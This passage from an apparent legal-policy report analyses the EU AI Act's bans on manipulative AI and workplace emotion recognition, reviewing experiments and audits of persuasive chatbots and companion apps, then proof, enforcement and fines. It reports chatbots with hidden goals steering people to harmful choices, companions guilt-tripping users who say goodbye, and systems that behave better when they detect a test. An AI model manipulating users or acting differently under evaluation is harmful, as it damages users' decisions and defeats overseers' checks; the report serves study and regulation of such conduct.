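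Participants suffered hardly any harm. They could swap their book for one dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. A company that sold novels this way might break consumer law, but an authority would struggle to find significant harm.

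### Chatbots told to steer people towards a worse choice

In the e-book experiment, the sponsored books were no worse than the others. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could lead people to choose something bad for them. The 233 participants considered hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful financial options included products that did not exist, and the emotional ones included self-blame. Participants talked to a neutral adviser, one with a hidden aim, or one with both a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

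Participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of the financial cases with the hidden-aim adviser and 28.3% with the neutral adviser (the paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%). In the emotional cases, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Adding the list of tactics barely changed these rates. Most participants found the manipulative advisers helpful. According to Jiang and colleagues, a later version of the study reports that a hidden aim multiplied the odds of an inferior choice by five to eight.

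This study provides some of the clearest evidence on distortion, because participants made choices that were worse by the experiment's own standard. But nobody lost money or went through a real conflict, and people may be more careful when the stakes are real. The study also had no adviser that openly and honestly argued for the worse option, so its results don't separate the effect of concealment from that of ordinary advocacy.

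Google DeepMind researchers addressed part of that problem in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered public policies, investments or health supplements. One group read one-sided information cards. A second talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal but also an instruction not to deceive. A third talked to the model after the researchers had explicitly told it to use manipulative tactics. The percentages below are calculated from the study's raw counts, and those for changed preferences cover only people who initially leaned the other way.

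| Outcome | Information cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Switched to the other investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Invested a small bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up some of a bonus for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

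In the policy experiments, the model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers told it to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they did not. Yet its effect on people's policy views and petition signing was nearly the same in both cases, with no significant increase from the instruction. Telling the model to manipulate clearly helped it change people's preferences only in the health experiments, and even there it did not lead significantly more people to give up part of their bonus.

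Some tactics may have made the model less persuasive. Conversations in which it appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs or behaviour, while belief change was more common when it attacked an out-group or tried to sow doubt about other sources. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. An authority that finds many guilt-inducing messages in a company's records has evidence that the technique was used, but must separately establish that it changed someone's decision.

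The counts of tactics are uncertain. An AI judge identified the tactics in the conversations. It agreed with experts 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but its accuracy against human judgements was only 57.3% on a set of difficult cases. People also disagreed with each other about those cases, so a better judge might not settle them.

Google DeepMind also uses such experiments to judge how dangerous its models are. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September of that year and set a threshold for models with powerful manipulative capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory and links it to systematic changes in beliefs and behaviour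 that could lead to severe harm. The threshold concerns what a model could do if someone misused it, so a model well below the threshold could still power a sales or companion app that breaches the ban.

### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

The best evidence about products on the market concerns how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, examined six of these apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged a few messages with the companion and said goodbye, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz, with 26.5% on Character.ai and 31.0% on Replika. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no such replies.

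The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each received one of six replies and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
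| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger led people to write more messages in reply to all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

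The audit shows that the technique exists in real products, and the experiment shows that it changes behaviour. But the researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave. The hint also promises more information, and participants spent part of the extra time hearing it. Most importantly, the largest effect was 82 seconds. The experiment did not test whether the effect persists, but if it does, someone who says goodbye five times a day would lose about 42 hours a year. That loss matters, but an authority would probably need evidence of lost sleep, dependence or worse to call it significant harm.

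Users may also not notice or mind the most effective tactic. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the replies and asked how they would react. The begging and the arm-grabbing made people more inclined to stop using the app, warn others and think that the company deserved a lawsuit. The hint had none of these effects, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. An authority that waited for complaints would therefore hear mostly about the cruder tactics.

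Guilt did not explain why people stayed, perhaps because they felt little of it towards a chatbot they had met 15 minutes earlier. Interviews with long-term users suggest that guilt matters more later. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that their companions frequently expressed needs, which made them feel responsible for the companion's well-being and under pressure to stay or return. One user's companion constantly asked her to reassure it that she loved it. Interviews have no comparison group and cannot show how common this is, but they cover months of attachment that a short experiment cannot reproduce.

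### Does reading someone's emotions make influence stronger?

There is very little experimental evidence on manipulation by AI systems, although developers are already building systems that respond to emotions. *Aura* (2026) describes a chatbot that changes its answer partway through in response to the user's facial reactions, and *Sympatheia* (2026) describes a voice assistant that adapts its replies to how the user feels. Research on such systems mostly measures whether users find them empathetic, helpful or satisfying, but a person may like a system more without it changing their decisions.

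*The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025) describes the trial that came closest to testing influence. A robot called NAO chose among eight versions of each question based on the emotion it had last recognised in the participant. Participants were offered a drink before they left, and their reaction was used to test whether persuasion had affected their behaviour. Accepting a drink is too small a decision to reveal much about loans, medical treatment or dependence on an AI companion.

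Jiang and colleagues found that models exploit distress that customers mention in writing, but did not test whether customers give in. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that personal data adds little to political persuasion, but their models did not track changes in people's moods. Current software often misreads feelings, so an adaptive system may respond to an emotion that the person does not have.

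Poor emotion recognition gives customers only limited protection, however. A sales system could learn that customers who speak in a certain way tend to accept a certain offer, without correctly identifying their emotion. To test this, researchers could give one chatbot live signals from each customer's voice and give an otherwise identical chatbot signals recorded from somebody else. Any difference in sales would come from adapting to the right person. The Commission gives the example of a company that secretly reads customers' emotions to sell them expensive products. That danger is plausible, but its size will remain unknown until someone publishes such a trial.

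### How close do the studies come to significant harm?

The people in these trials gave up only a few dollars, a signature or a minute and a half of their time, partly by design. Google DeepMind's researchers explain that they measured smaller effects because they could not ethically cause real harm. Sabour and colleagues rightly excluded people whose physical or mental health might have made the experiment distressing, but this removed many of the people a manipulative system is most likely to harm. The ban may apply even when a system harms only a minority of people, so an average result for healthy volunteers can make a dangerous product look harmless.

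Longer studies do not isolate manipulation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people used a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, the trial did not assign people to heavy use, so lonely people may have used the chatbot more. It also varied the chatbot's voice and the type of conversation, but did not add or remove any manipulative tactic.

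Another trial complicates the common comparison of AI companion use with addiction. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Companions may still be harmful, but an authority cannot treat frequent use alone as a sign of addiction.

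Most participants in the large trials lived in Britain or the United States. In Google DeepMind's experiments, results from India differed significantly from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The same percentages may therefore not hold in Poland or Portugal, or in languages other than English.

Researchers could study serious harm without causing it by removing a manipulative tactic for a random half of an app's existing users, rather than exposing new people to it. They could follow both halves for a year, recording sleep, spending, contact with friends and use of mental health care. The users without the tactic would be no worse off than before, and any lasting difference between the halves would show the tactic's effect on those still exposed to it. Such a trial would need the company's cooperation, and if early results showed serious harm, the researchers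 would have to stop the trial and remove the tactic for everyone.

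## How could an authority prove manipulation in a real case?

An authority has to prove every condition of the manipulation ban. Usually the product is already on sale, the company holds nearly all the records, and nobody has assigned customers to a comparison group, whereas researchers running an experiment decide in advance who talks to which chatbot.

Suppose an online lender uses a chatbot to sell expensive loans, and a consumer organisation complains that the chatbot invents deadlines and frightens customers who hesitate.

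### Evidence for each condition

| Condition | Most useful evidence | What the lender may reply |
|---|---|---|
| It supplied or used an AI system | Technical specifications, contracts, version history | An employee wrote the message by hand |
| The system used a prohibited technique | Instructions to the model, training objectives, conversation logs, test results | These were isolated errors |
| The technique distorted behaviour | The lender's own experiments, independent experiments, expert testimony | Customers wanted the loan anyway |
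| Significant harm followed or was reasonably likely | Arrears, complaints, medical records, internal warnings | Something else caused the harm |

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Manipulatieve, misleidende en uitbuitende AI-systemen* (2024), the paper that opened the Dutch data protection authority's consultation on the ban, first requires proof that the practice is based on AI. This is usually the easiest condition to prove, but it can be disputed. If an employee typed "offer ends tonight" into a template that appears in every conversation, the lender can argue that the message has nothing to do with AI. That argument is weaker if the model chooses which customers see the message. An authority could tell from logs and version history which of these happened.

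For the second condition, an authority would look for a document that reveals a plan to manipulate people, but it should not count on finding one. The European Commission notes in its Guidelines that companies often leave a manipulative objective out of their instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. Training objectives are more informative. Rewarding a model for every signed contract, whether or not the customer can afford it, encourages the model to pressure people. But most sales software is designed to increase sales, so the authority also needs logs that show the model regularly inventing deadlines.

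Companies often hire "red teams", testers who try to make a system misbehave before its release. Their reports can show that the technique exists and that the company knew about it. Krook notes that Meta red-teamed its celebrity chatbots for "thousands of hours" before launching them in 2023, and concludes that large technology companies can foresee the problems of these products. An authority would need to see the findings, because testing for offensive language, for example, does not show that a company foresaw emotional dependence.

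The best evidence of distortion may be the lender's own A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. If the lender tested the chatbot with and without false deadlines and kept the deadlines because they sold more loans, the results would show that the technique worked, and the decision to keep it would suggest that the lender used it on purpose. A psychologist could explain why a false deadline stops people from comparing offers, but expert testimony alone would probably not be enough, since the CJEU held in *Compass Banca* that a risk of bias does not by itself prove distortion.

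Arrears and debt collection records could show the harm from the loans. To find psychological harm, the authority should read some users' complete chat histories. Krook describes how a chatbot can worsen someone's mental state over months through conversations that each seem insignificant, and mentions a user with an eating disorder who received weight-loss advice. Such advice looks harmless to an inspector who reads messages at random.

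### Powers to obtain the evidence

National authorities get most of their powers from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on checking products sold in the EU. They can demand documents, technical specifications and data wherever a company stores them. They can also enter business premises, inspect without warning, obtain a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. To investigate a chatbot, officials could open accounts posing as ordinary customers. Authorities can use any information as evidence, whatever its format, so they may rely on screenshots from customers or a researcher's dataset.

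Source code is harder to get. Article 74 of the AI Act gives authorities access to it only for high-risk systems. They must make a reasoned request, need the code to check compliance with the high-risk requirements, and have found that other tests failed or were insufficient. The article also gives them full access to training data, again only for high-risk systems. A chatbot that only sells loans is probably not high-risk, but one that also assesses customers' creditworthiness would be. For other systems, a national authority could rely on its general power to access "embedded software", but a company might argue that a model running on its servers does not count as embedded.

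The AI Office, which supervises chatbots whose provider also built the underlying model, is in a stronger position. Under the European Union's Omnibus, it can order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how it works, even if the system is not high-risk. It can also order the company to keep data, question staff during inspections and appoint outside experts. A company that ignores a binding request for information risks a fine, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

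Access to a working copy of the model is usually more useful than access to source code. A chatbot's behaviour depends mainly on its training and its instructions, so the code that runs it may contain no trace of a false deadline. With a working copy, experts can ask it the same question a thousand times, change one instruction and see whether the false deadlines disappear.

These powers have limits:

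- **Proportionality and privacy:** Authorities must respect fundamental rights and data protection law. Conversations about debt or illness are sensitive, so an authority should normally ask for a sample without names before it asks for everything.
- **Court approval:** Member states may require an authority to go to court before it uses some powers. When the AI Office needs a national judge's approval for an inspection, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not question whether the inspection is necessary.
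- **Secrecy:** Authorities must protect trade secrets. However, the Omnibus allows the AI Office to disclose and use information that it needs to prove a breach.
- **Rights of defence:** An authority must give exact reasons for its decision and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond beforehand. Companies under investigation by the AI Office can also negotiate access to its file.

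In competition cases, the CJEU has long allowed the Commission to demand existing documents but not answers that would amount to admitting a breach. The same distinction probably applies here. The lender would have to hand over its A/B tests but could refuse to say whether it had manipulated its customers.

### Who has to prove what

The Act does not specify who bears the burden of proof under the manipulation ban, but it is almost certainly the authority. EU competition law, which carries fines of a similar size, requires the authority to prove the breach and gives the company the benefit of any doubt. Market surveillance authorities must also respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes the presumption of innocence.

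How much an authority has to prove is less clear. The European Commission asks for a "plausible" causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. It accepts a "sufficient indication" that the system is likely to distort behaviour or is capable of doing so.

At least for fines, the better reading of "plausible" is that an authority must properly prove a risk of injury but need not prove an injury. The word could also mean that an authority may act on a reasonable suspicion. However, the Act covers harm that is "reasonably likely", which lowers what the authority must show but not how sure a court must be. An expert's opinion that false deadlines could conceivably lead people into debt does not show that such debt is reasonably likely. An urgent order to switch off the deadlines could reasonably rest on weaker evidence than a fine of several million euros.

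It is also unclear who must prove whether the provider took precautions. In its well-being chatbot example, the European Commission lists the provider's failure to take precautions among the facts that suffice for a breach, which suggests that the authority has to prove the failure. In practice, though, the provider knows what precautions it took. Once the authority has shown that the system seriously harms people, a provider that produces no record of precautions will struggle to convince anyone that it took any.

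Public consultations focused on definitions rather than proof. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked 14 questions, none of them about how to prove a breach. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced next steps on Guidance on Manipulative, Deceptive and Exploitative AI systems* (2024), respondents found "significant harm" and "material distortion" unclear and raised the difference between individual and group harm. Unclear definitions also make a breach harder to prove, because nobody can design a good test without knowing what it should measure.

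The European Commission (2025) records similar complaints and requests for measurable standards in a report on its own consultation. In that consultation, 26.4% of respondents said they knew of an AI system that met every element of the manipulation ban. Their examples included deepfake scams, social media algorithms and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used data from millions of Facebook profiles. Some of these may well be breaches, but describing a suspicious technique is much easier than showing that it changed a decision and caused serious harm.

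Legal scholars have also written more about what the ban should cover than about how to prove a breach, though Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius have raised doubts about admissions of intent, and Hinrichs and De Hert about the threshold for distortion.

### The loan chatbot in numbers

Suppose experts randomly assign people to the lender's chatbot or to a neutral one that only answers questions, then record how many choose a loan they cannot afford. 20% of people using the neutral chatbot do so, compared with 26% of those using the lender's chatbot.

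With about 770 people in each group, the test has 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of six percentage points four times out of five. The risk of a false alarm is limited to 5% if the chatbots in fact have the same effect. At this sample size, the percentages correspond to 154 harmful loans with the neutral chatbot and 200 with the lender's. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1.8 to 10.2 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

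The test therefore shows an effect on the group but does not identify the borrowers who would otherwise have refused the loan. If the lender's chatbot deterred nobody from borrowing, 154 of its 200 borrowers would have taken the loan anyway and 46 took it because of the chatbot. If nothing else is known about a borrower, the probability that the chatbot caused their choice is 46 out of 200, or 23%.

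But a pushy chatbot may also drive some people away. If it put off 54 people who would have borrowed after talking to the neutral chatbot, it must have persuaded 100 others for the total to be the same.

| People in the group with the lender's chatbot | It puts nobody off | It puts 54 people off |
|---|---|---|
| Would borrow with either chatbot | 154 | 100 |
| Borrow only because of the lender's chatbot | 46 | 100 |
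| All borrowers | 200 | 200 |
| Probability that it caused a given borrower's choice | 23% | 50% |

The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it never shows what the same person would have done with the other chatbot. If the true rates are 20% and 26%, the probability is at least 23% and could in theory be as high as 100%.

A case under the ban could still succeed despite this uncertainty. The ban covers likely effects on groups, so the authority does not have to name the people whose decisions changed. If 100,000 similar customers use the chatbot each year, the best estimate is 6,000 additional harmful loans a year. The authority would still have to prove that the chatbot used a prohibited technique, that the technique impaired informed decisions, and that the loans do significant harm.

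An individual who sues for compensation has to show that the chatbot caused their own loss. The European Commission leaves the burden of proof in such claims to liability law, which differs between countries. Irish courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, while German courts normally need to be convinced that it is true. A 23% probability that the chatbot caused the loss would not meet either standard. A borrower could have a stronger case with a personal record, such as a conversation in which they said they would compare offers first, and evidence that they signed minutes after the chatbot invented a deadline.

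The comparison with a neutral chatbot also leaves the lender free to argue that its chatbot is simply a good salesperson, and selling loans is lawful. The experts would need a third group, whose chatbot promotes the loan just as strongly but uses no false deadlines or frightening messages. If 24% of that group borrowed, the prohibited techniques would account for only two of the six percentage points. Detecting that difference with the same statistical power would require about 7,360 people per group, which is expensive for an authority but easy for a lender with a million customers.

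An authority cannot ethically offer people ruinous loans, so it would have to use imaginary ones, ask the lender to remove the false deadlines for a random half of its customers, or rely on the lender's earlier records.

### When the influence is personal, temporary or hidden

A system that exploits only some people may barely change the average. If 5% of customers are especially anxious, and the chatbot raises the share of them who borrow from 20% to 60% without affecting anyone else, the share of all customers who borrow rises only from 20% to 22%. A test of all customers would need about 6,500 people per group to detect that change. If the authority could identify the anxious customers and test only them, about 23 per group would be enough.

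The authority should therefore find out which information the system uses to tailor its messages, then test its effect on the groups it singles out. It should choose those groups in advance, because if it checked 20 unrelated groups at the 5% significance level, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one effect that did not exist. For highly personalised manipulation, the Commission also accepts an assessment from the perspective of a specific individual, and that person's logs may be more useful than an average across a group.

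A company can change a chatbot after its release by retraining it, editing its instructions or replacing the model behind it, so the version that invented deadlines may no longer exist when an authority opens a case. The AI Act requires automatic logging only for high-risk systems, and privacy law gives companies a reason to delete old conversations. The AI Office can order a company to preserve evidence, but the minimum powers that the European Union's product regulation lists for national authorities do not include such orders. An authority that suspects manipulation should therefore copy logs and secure the current version early. Time limits are less of a problem, since the AI Office can impose a fine up to five years after a continuing breach ends.

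Some systems may also behave better when they detect a test. An authority can check for this by comparing the system's answers in an announced inspection with those it gives to undercover accounts. A large difference would itself be evidence of deception, because the European Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that suspends its undesired behaviour during evaluations.

People who do not notice a manipulative technique will not complain about it. The definition of a serious incident in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes deaths and serious harm to health, but companies must report serious incidents to the authorities only for high-risk systems. So the maker of a companion app outside that category need not report a user's suicide under that rule. Authorities can still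 investigate without a complaint. The EU's whistleblower rules also protect employees who report a breach, which matters because an employee may be the only person who knows that a technique exists.

The European Commission writes that a system's opacity "may affect the conclusion" about causation, but doesn't say in which direction. Opacity could count against a company that has made its system impossible to check, or it could leave the authority without enough evidence. Since nobody can fully explain how a large language model arrives at each sentence, opacity should count against the company only if the company could have kept better records.

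An authority does not need to explain how the model works to prove distortion, because the loan experiment compares people's decisions. Opacity is a greater obstacle to proving that manipulation was "purposeful", especially in the sense proposed by Franklin and colleagues, which depends on what the system predicted its words would achieve. Experts could test this indirectly by retraining a copy without the reward for signed contracts. If the false deadlines disappeared, the reward probably produced them.

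### Would new rules make proof easier?

A legal presumption could help authorities by treating a fact as true unless the company disproves it. The new EU product liability directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, presumes that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to. It also allows courts to presume causation in some technically complex cases. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help the borrowers. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive also contained a presumption about causation, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

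In a related area, the Dutch consumer authority (ACM) wants an explicit ban on selling fake reviews, under which the trader would carry the burden of proof. ACM's *Additional technical recommendations on digital fairness* explains that authorities now struggle to act because the sale takes place between two traders, outside consumer law, and authorities must prove the seller's role. A trader can show where its reviews came from, but a lender would find it much harder to prove that its chatbot had never impaired anyone's decision.

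A narrow presumption would be fairer. If a company's records show that a false or threatening message increased sales and the company kept using it, the law could presume that the message distorted behaviour. The company could rebut this with a better experiment. The authority should still have to prove significant harm, because if every condition were presumed, a company would face the Act's highest fines unless it could prove its innocence.

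Mandatory testing would deal with the shortage of evidence more directly. The law could require providers of widely used sales and companion chatbots to compare their products regularly with versions that lack suspect techniques, and to keep the results. At present, a company can avoid creating evidence against itself by not testing for manipulation, and can then say that it did not know. A duty to test would remove that advantage. But companies would choose comparisons that make their products look good unless the authority approved the design first, and a small company may not have 770 customers to test. The European Union's product regulation already allows the Commission to designate public laboratories that test products for authorities and develop new methods. These laboratories could also run the tests for small companies if legislators changed the rule that limits their services to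 public bodies.

Researchers could find techniques that neither customers nor authorities notice. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, but most companion apps are too small to qualify. Without such access, De Freitas and colleagues could count companion apps' manipulative replies but could not see what the apps' real users did next. A right to request anonymised A/B test results would let researchers see this while revealing far less about individuals than their conversations would. Legislators could start with this right, since the companies have already collected the data and researchers would not need to expose anyone to further manipulation.

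## Who enforces the bans, and what has been enforced?

Authorities gained most of their powers to collect such evidence only on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the two bans began to apply. Companies could already be fined during the last twelve of those months, but authorities could hardly use the Act to pursue the fines.

### Who supervises whom

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes how three types of authority share enforcement. The AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model. It also supervises AI systems integrated into the very large online platforms and search engines that the Commission designates under the Digital Services Act, such as Instagram, TikTok and Google Search. The European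 Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU administration's own privacy regulator, covers AI systems used by EU institutions, bodies and agencies. National market surveillance authorities cover the rest.

Under the European Union's Omnibus, the AI Office is also responsible when two companies in the same group built the model and the system. But national authorities still supervise some systems even if one company built both, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and some provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. Most importantly for the two bans, the AI Office supervises a deployer only if that deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group.

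| Suspected breach | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A chatbot sold by the company that trained its model deceives users | AI Office |
| The recommender system of a very large video platform manipulates viewers | AI Office |
| A lender's chatbot, built on another company's model, invents deadlines | National authority |
| An employer uses another company's general-purpose voice assistant to track its staff's moods | National authority for the employer, AI Office for the assistant's provider |
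| An EU agency analyses its employees' voices for anger | EDPS |

National authorities will handle most cases under the emotion recognition ban, because employers and schools are usually deployers of software somebody else built. Responsibility for the manipulation ban is more evenly divided and can change. The AI Office supervises a companion app that runs on its maker's own general-purpose model, but a national authority takes over if the company switches to a model downloaded from elsewhere. The Omnibus has no specific rule for an investigation already open when the company switches.

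Under Recital 32 of the Omnibus, supervision of large platforms' AI systems starts with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. The AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act. But authorities may use information obtained under one of these laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If officials found signs of manipulation in a social network's audit, the AI Office might have to collect the same evidence again.

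### Late and divided national authorities

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. More than nine months later, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) said the process was still unfinished. The Omnibus cites the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. When enforcement began in August, the Commission warned that its success would depend on countries properly designating and funding their authorities. None of these documents lists the countries that were late.

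Naming an authority is also not enough to enforce the bans. Italy's AI law of September 2025 made the national cybersecurity agency the market surveillance authority. But a decree on the national authorities' powers was still a draft on 29 July 2026, four days before enforcement began, when the Italian data protection authority gave its opinion on it (Garante Privacy, 2026).

Ireland has spread enforcement among existing regulators. UC Today reports, without citing an official document, that the Workplace Relations Commission, which deals with employment disputes, will enforce the emotion recognition ban in Irish workplaces, and that the data protection authority, the CNIL, will enforce it in France. The French government's plan of September 2025 also gave emotion recognition to the CNIL, and it gave the manipulation ban to the consumer protection authority and the media regulator. In Germany,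 the government's draft law made the network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the central authority. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority has led the preparatory work on both bans and expects to share enforcement with other regulators.

A company that sells the same voice analysis software in these countries may therefore face an employment body, two privacy regulators and a network regulator. An employment body knows how managers put pressure on staff but may have nobody who can examine a machine-learning model. A network regulator is more likely to have the technical expertise but lack the knowledge of workplaces. The regulators share the Commission's Guidelines as a starting point, but the Guidelines cannot oblige them to reach the same result.

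### From complaint to decision

Under Article 85 of the Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if the breach did not affect them. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not give the complainant a right to a decision.

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises. According to *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, complainants must give their names and contact details, say where the incident occurred and describe it in detail. The AI Office may pass a complaint to a national authority if the complainant consents.

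A separate whistleblower tool is open to people with a professional connection to the providers that the AI Office supervises. They can remain anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The law firm Sorainen reported the tool's launch on 25 November 2025. A call-centre agent whose employer bought mood-tracking software from a small supplier can normally use neither tool and has to contact the national authority. The AI Office's third channel, for companies that build on other companies' models, does not cover the bans.

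Suppose the complaint concerns the lender with the false deadlines, which operates in several countries and uses another company's model. A national authority would proceed as follows:

1. It examines the chatbot. If it finds a breach, it orders the lender to correct or withdraw the chatbot, within 15 working days at most.
2. If the problem extends to other countries, it informs the Commission and their authorities. The lender has to correct the chatbot everywhere in the EU.
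3. If the lender does not comply, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the chatbot in its own country and notifies the others.
4. The other authorities and the Commission have 30 days to object, compared with three months for most other breaches of the Act. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must also act.
5. If somebody objects, the Commission decides within 60 days of the notification whether the measure was justified. Its decision binds all member states.

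These deadlines are short, but they start only once an authority has investigated, and the Act sets no time limit for the investigation. National law governs the fine separately, and in some countries only a court can impose it. Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act does not give one national authority the lead in cross-border cases. Authorities in several countries could therefore each fine the lender, although each would have to take the others' fines into account.

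If the lender had built the underlying model itself, the AI Office would normally be responsible. The Office can act on a complaint, on its own initiative or at the request of a national authority, and it must answer an authority's request within four months. It can ask a company for information by simple request or by binding decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but if it replies, the reply must not be misleading.

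Once the European Commission has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open a formal investigation, and it must tell the company if it does. Before it finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. It can then order changes, impose a fine, or do both, and it must publish the decision with the company's name. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

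The company can also offer commitments, such as removing the false deadlines and letting an outside expert check the chatbot. The AI Office can make these binding and close the case without finding a breach. This could protect customers years earlier than a contested decision would, but borrowers who later sued would have no official finding to rely on. A company that breaks its commitments risks a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover, less than half the maximum for breaking the ban itself. The AI Office can also reopen the original case, and commitments are a serious alternative to a fine only if it is willing to do so.

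### How high can the fines go?

The maximum fine is usually EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above EUR 500 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees and meet certain financial limits, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to be SMEs, but only for breaches of the Act's other rules, not the bans.

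| Organisation | Annual turnover | Maximum fine for breaking a ban |
|---|---|---|
| SME | EUR 20 million | EUR 1.4 million |
| Small mid-cap | EUR 100 million | EUR 35 million |
| Large company | EUR 2 billion | EUR 140 million |
| EU institution or agency | Not applicable | EUR 1.5 million |

A growing company's maximum fine can thus rise about tenfold when it stops being an SME. The Omnibus softens this by requiring member states to consider the economic viability of small mid-caps when imposing penalties. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a public school that monitors its pupils' emotions might face no fine even if a private school in the same town could face a large one for doing the same.

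When authorities set a fine, Article 99 requires them to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered. They must also consider the company's size and market share, what it gained, whether it acted intentionally or negligently, what precautions it had taken, and any fines for the same conduct under other laws. Reporting the breach, cooperating with the authority and limiting the harm count in the company's favour. If the lender kept the false deadlines after its own tests had shown that they worked, it could expect a much higher fine than a lender that discovered the problem, reported it and released customers from their loans.

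The Omnibus is ambiguous about the maximum fine the AI Office can impose for breaching the bans. It refers to the ordinary maximum for the bans, but it also applies the lower maximum of EUR 15 million or 3% to breaches of "any applicable provision" of the Act. A company could argue that this phrase includes Article 5. The argument is weak, because the higher maximum covers only Article 5, and referring to it would serve no purpose if the lower one applied instead.

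The Commission reads the bans narrowly partly because of the size of these fines. But the bans are also the basis for orders to correct or withdraw a product, so an authority that reads a ban narrowly to avoid a harsh fine also gives up these milder measures.

### Which cases have there been?

A limited search in early December 2026 found no fine under either ban and no decision that anyone had breached one. The search may have missed cases, partly because the Act does not generally require national authorities to publish their decisions. No reference to the Court of Justice on either ban was known by then.

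The only decision found that cites either ban is Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), which concerns the Italian company Myndoor. Myndoor sells employers an add-on for the workplace chat services Slack and Teams. Employees who choose to switch it on receive well-being suggestions and an estimate of their stress level based on the wording of their messages. Employers could request a weekly report on the average stress level if at least ten employees used the add-on.

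The Italian authority inspected Myndoor in June 2025, after the press reported that public bodies were using the product. It found that only one company had received a report and that this company could not have identified individual employees. It therefore found no violation and imposed no fine. But it warned Myndoor that future reports could break the law, because some employers might work out whose stress a report described. In a firm with ten employees, for example, a report would reveal that all of them were using the add-on.

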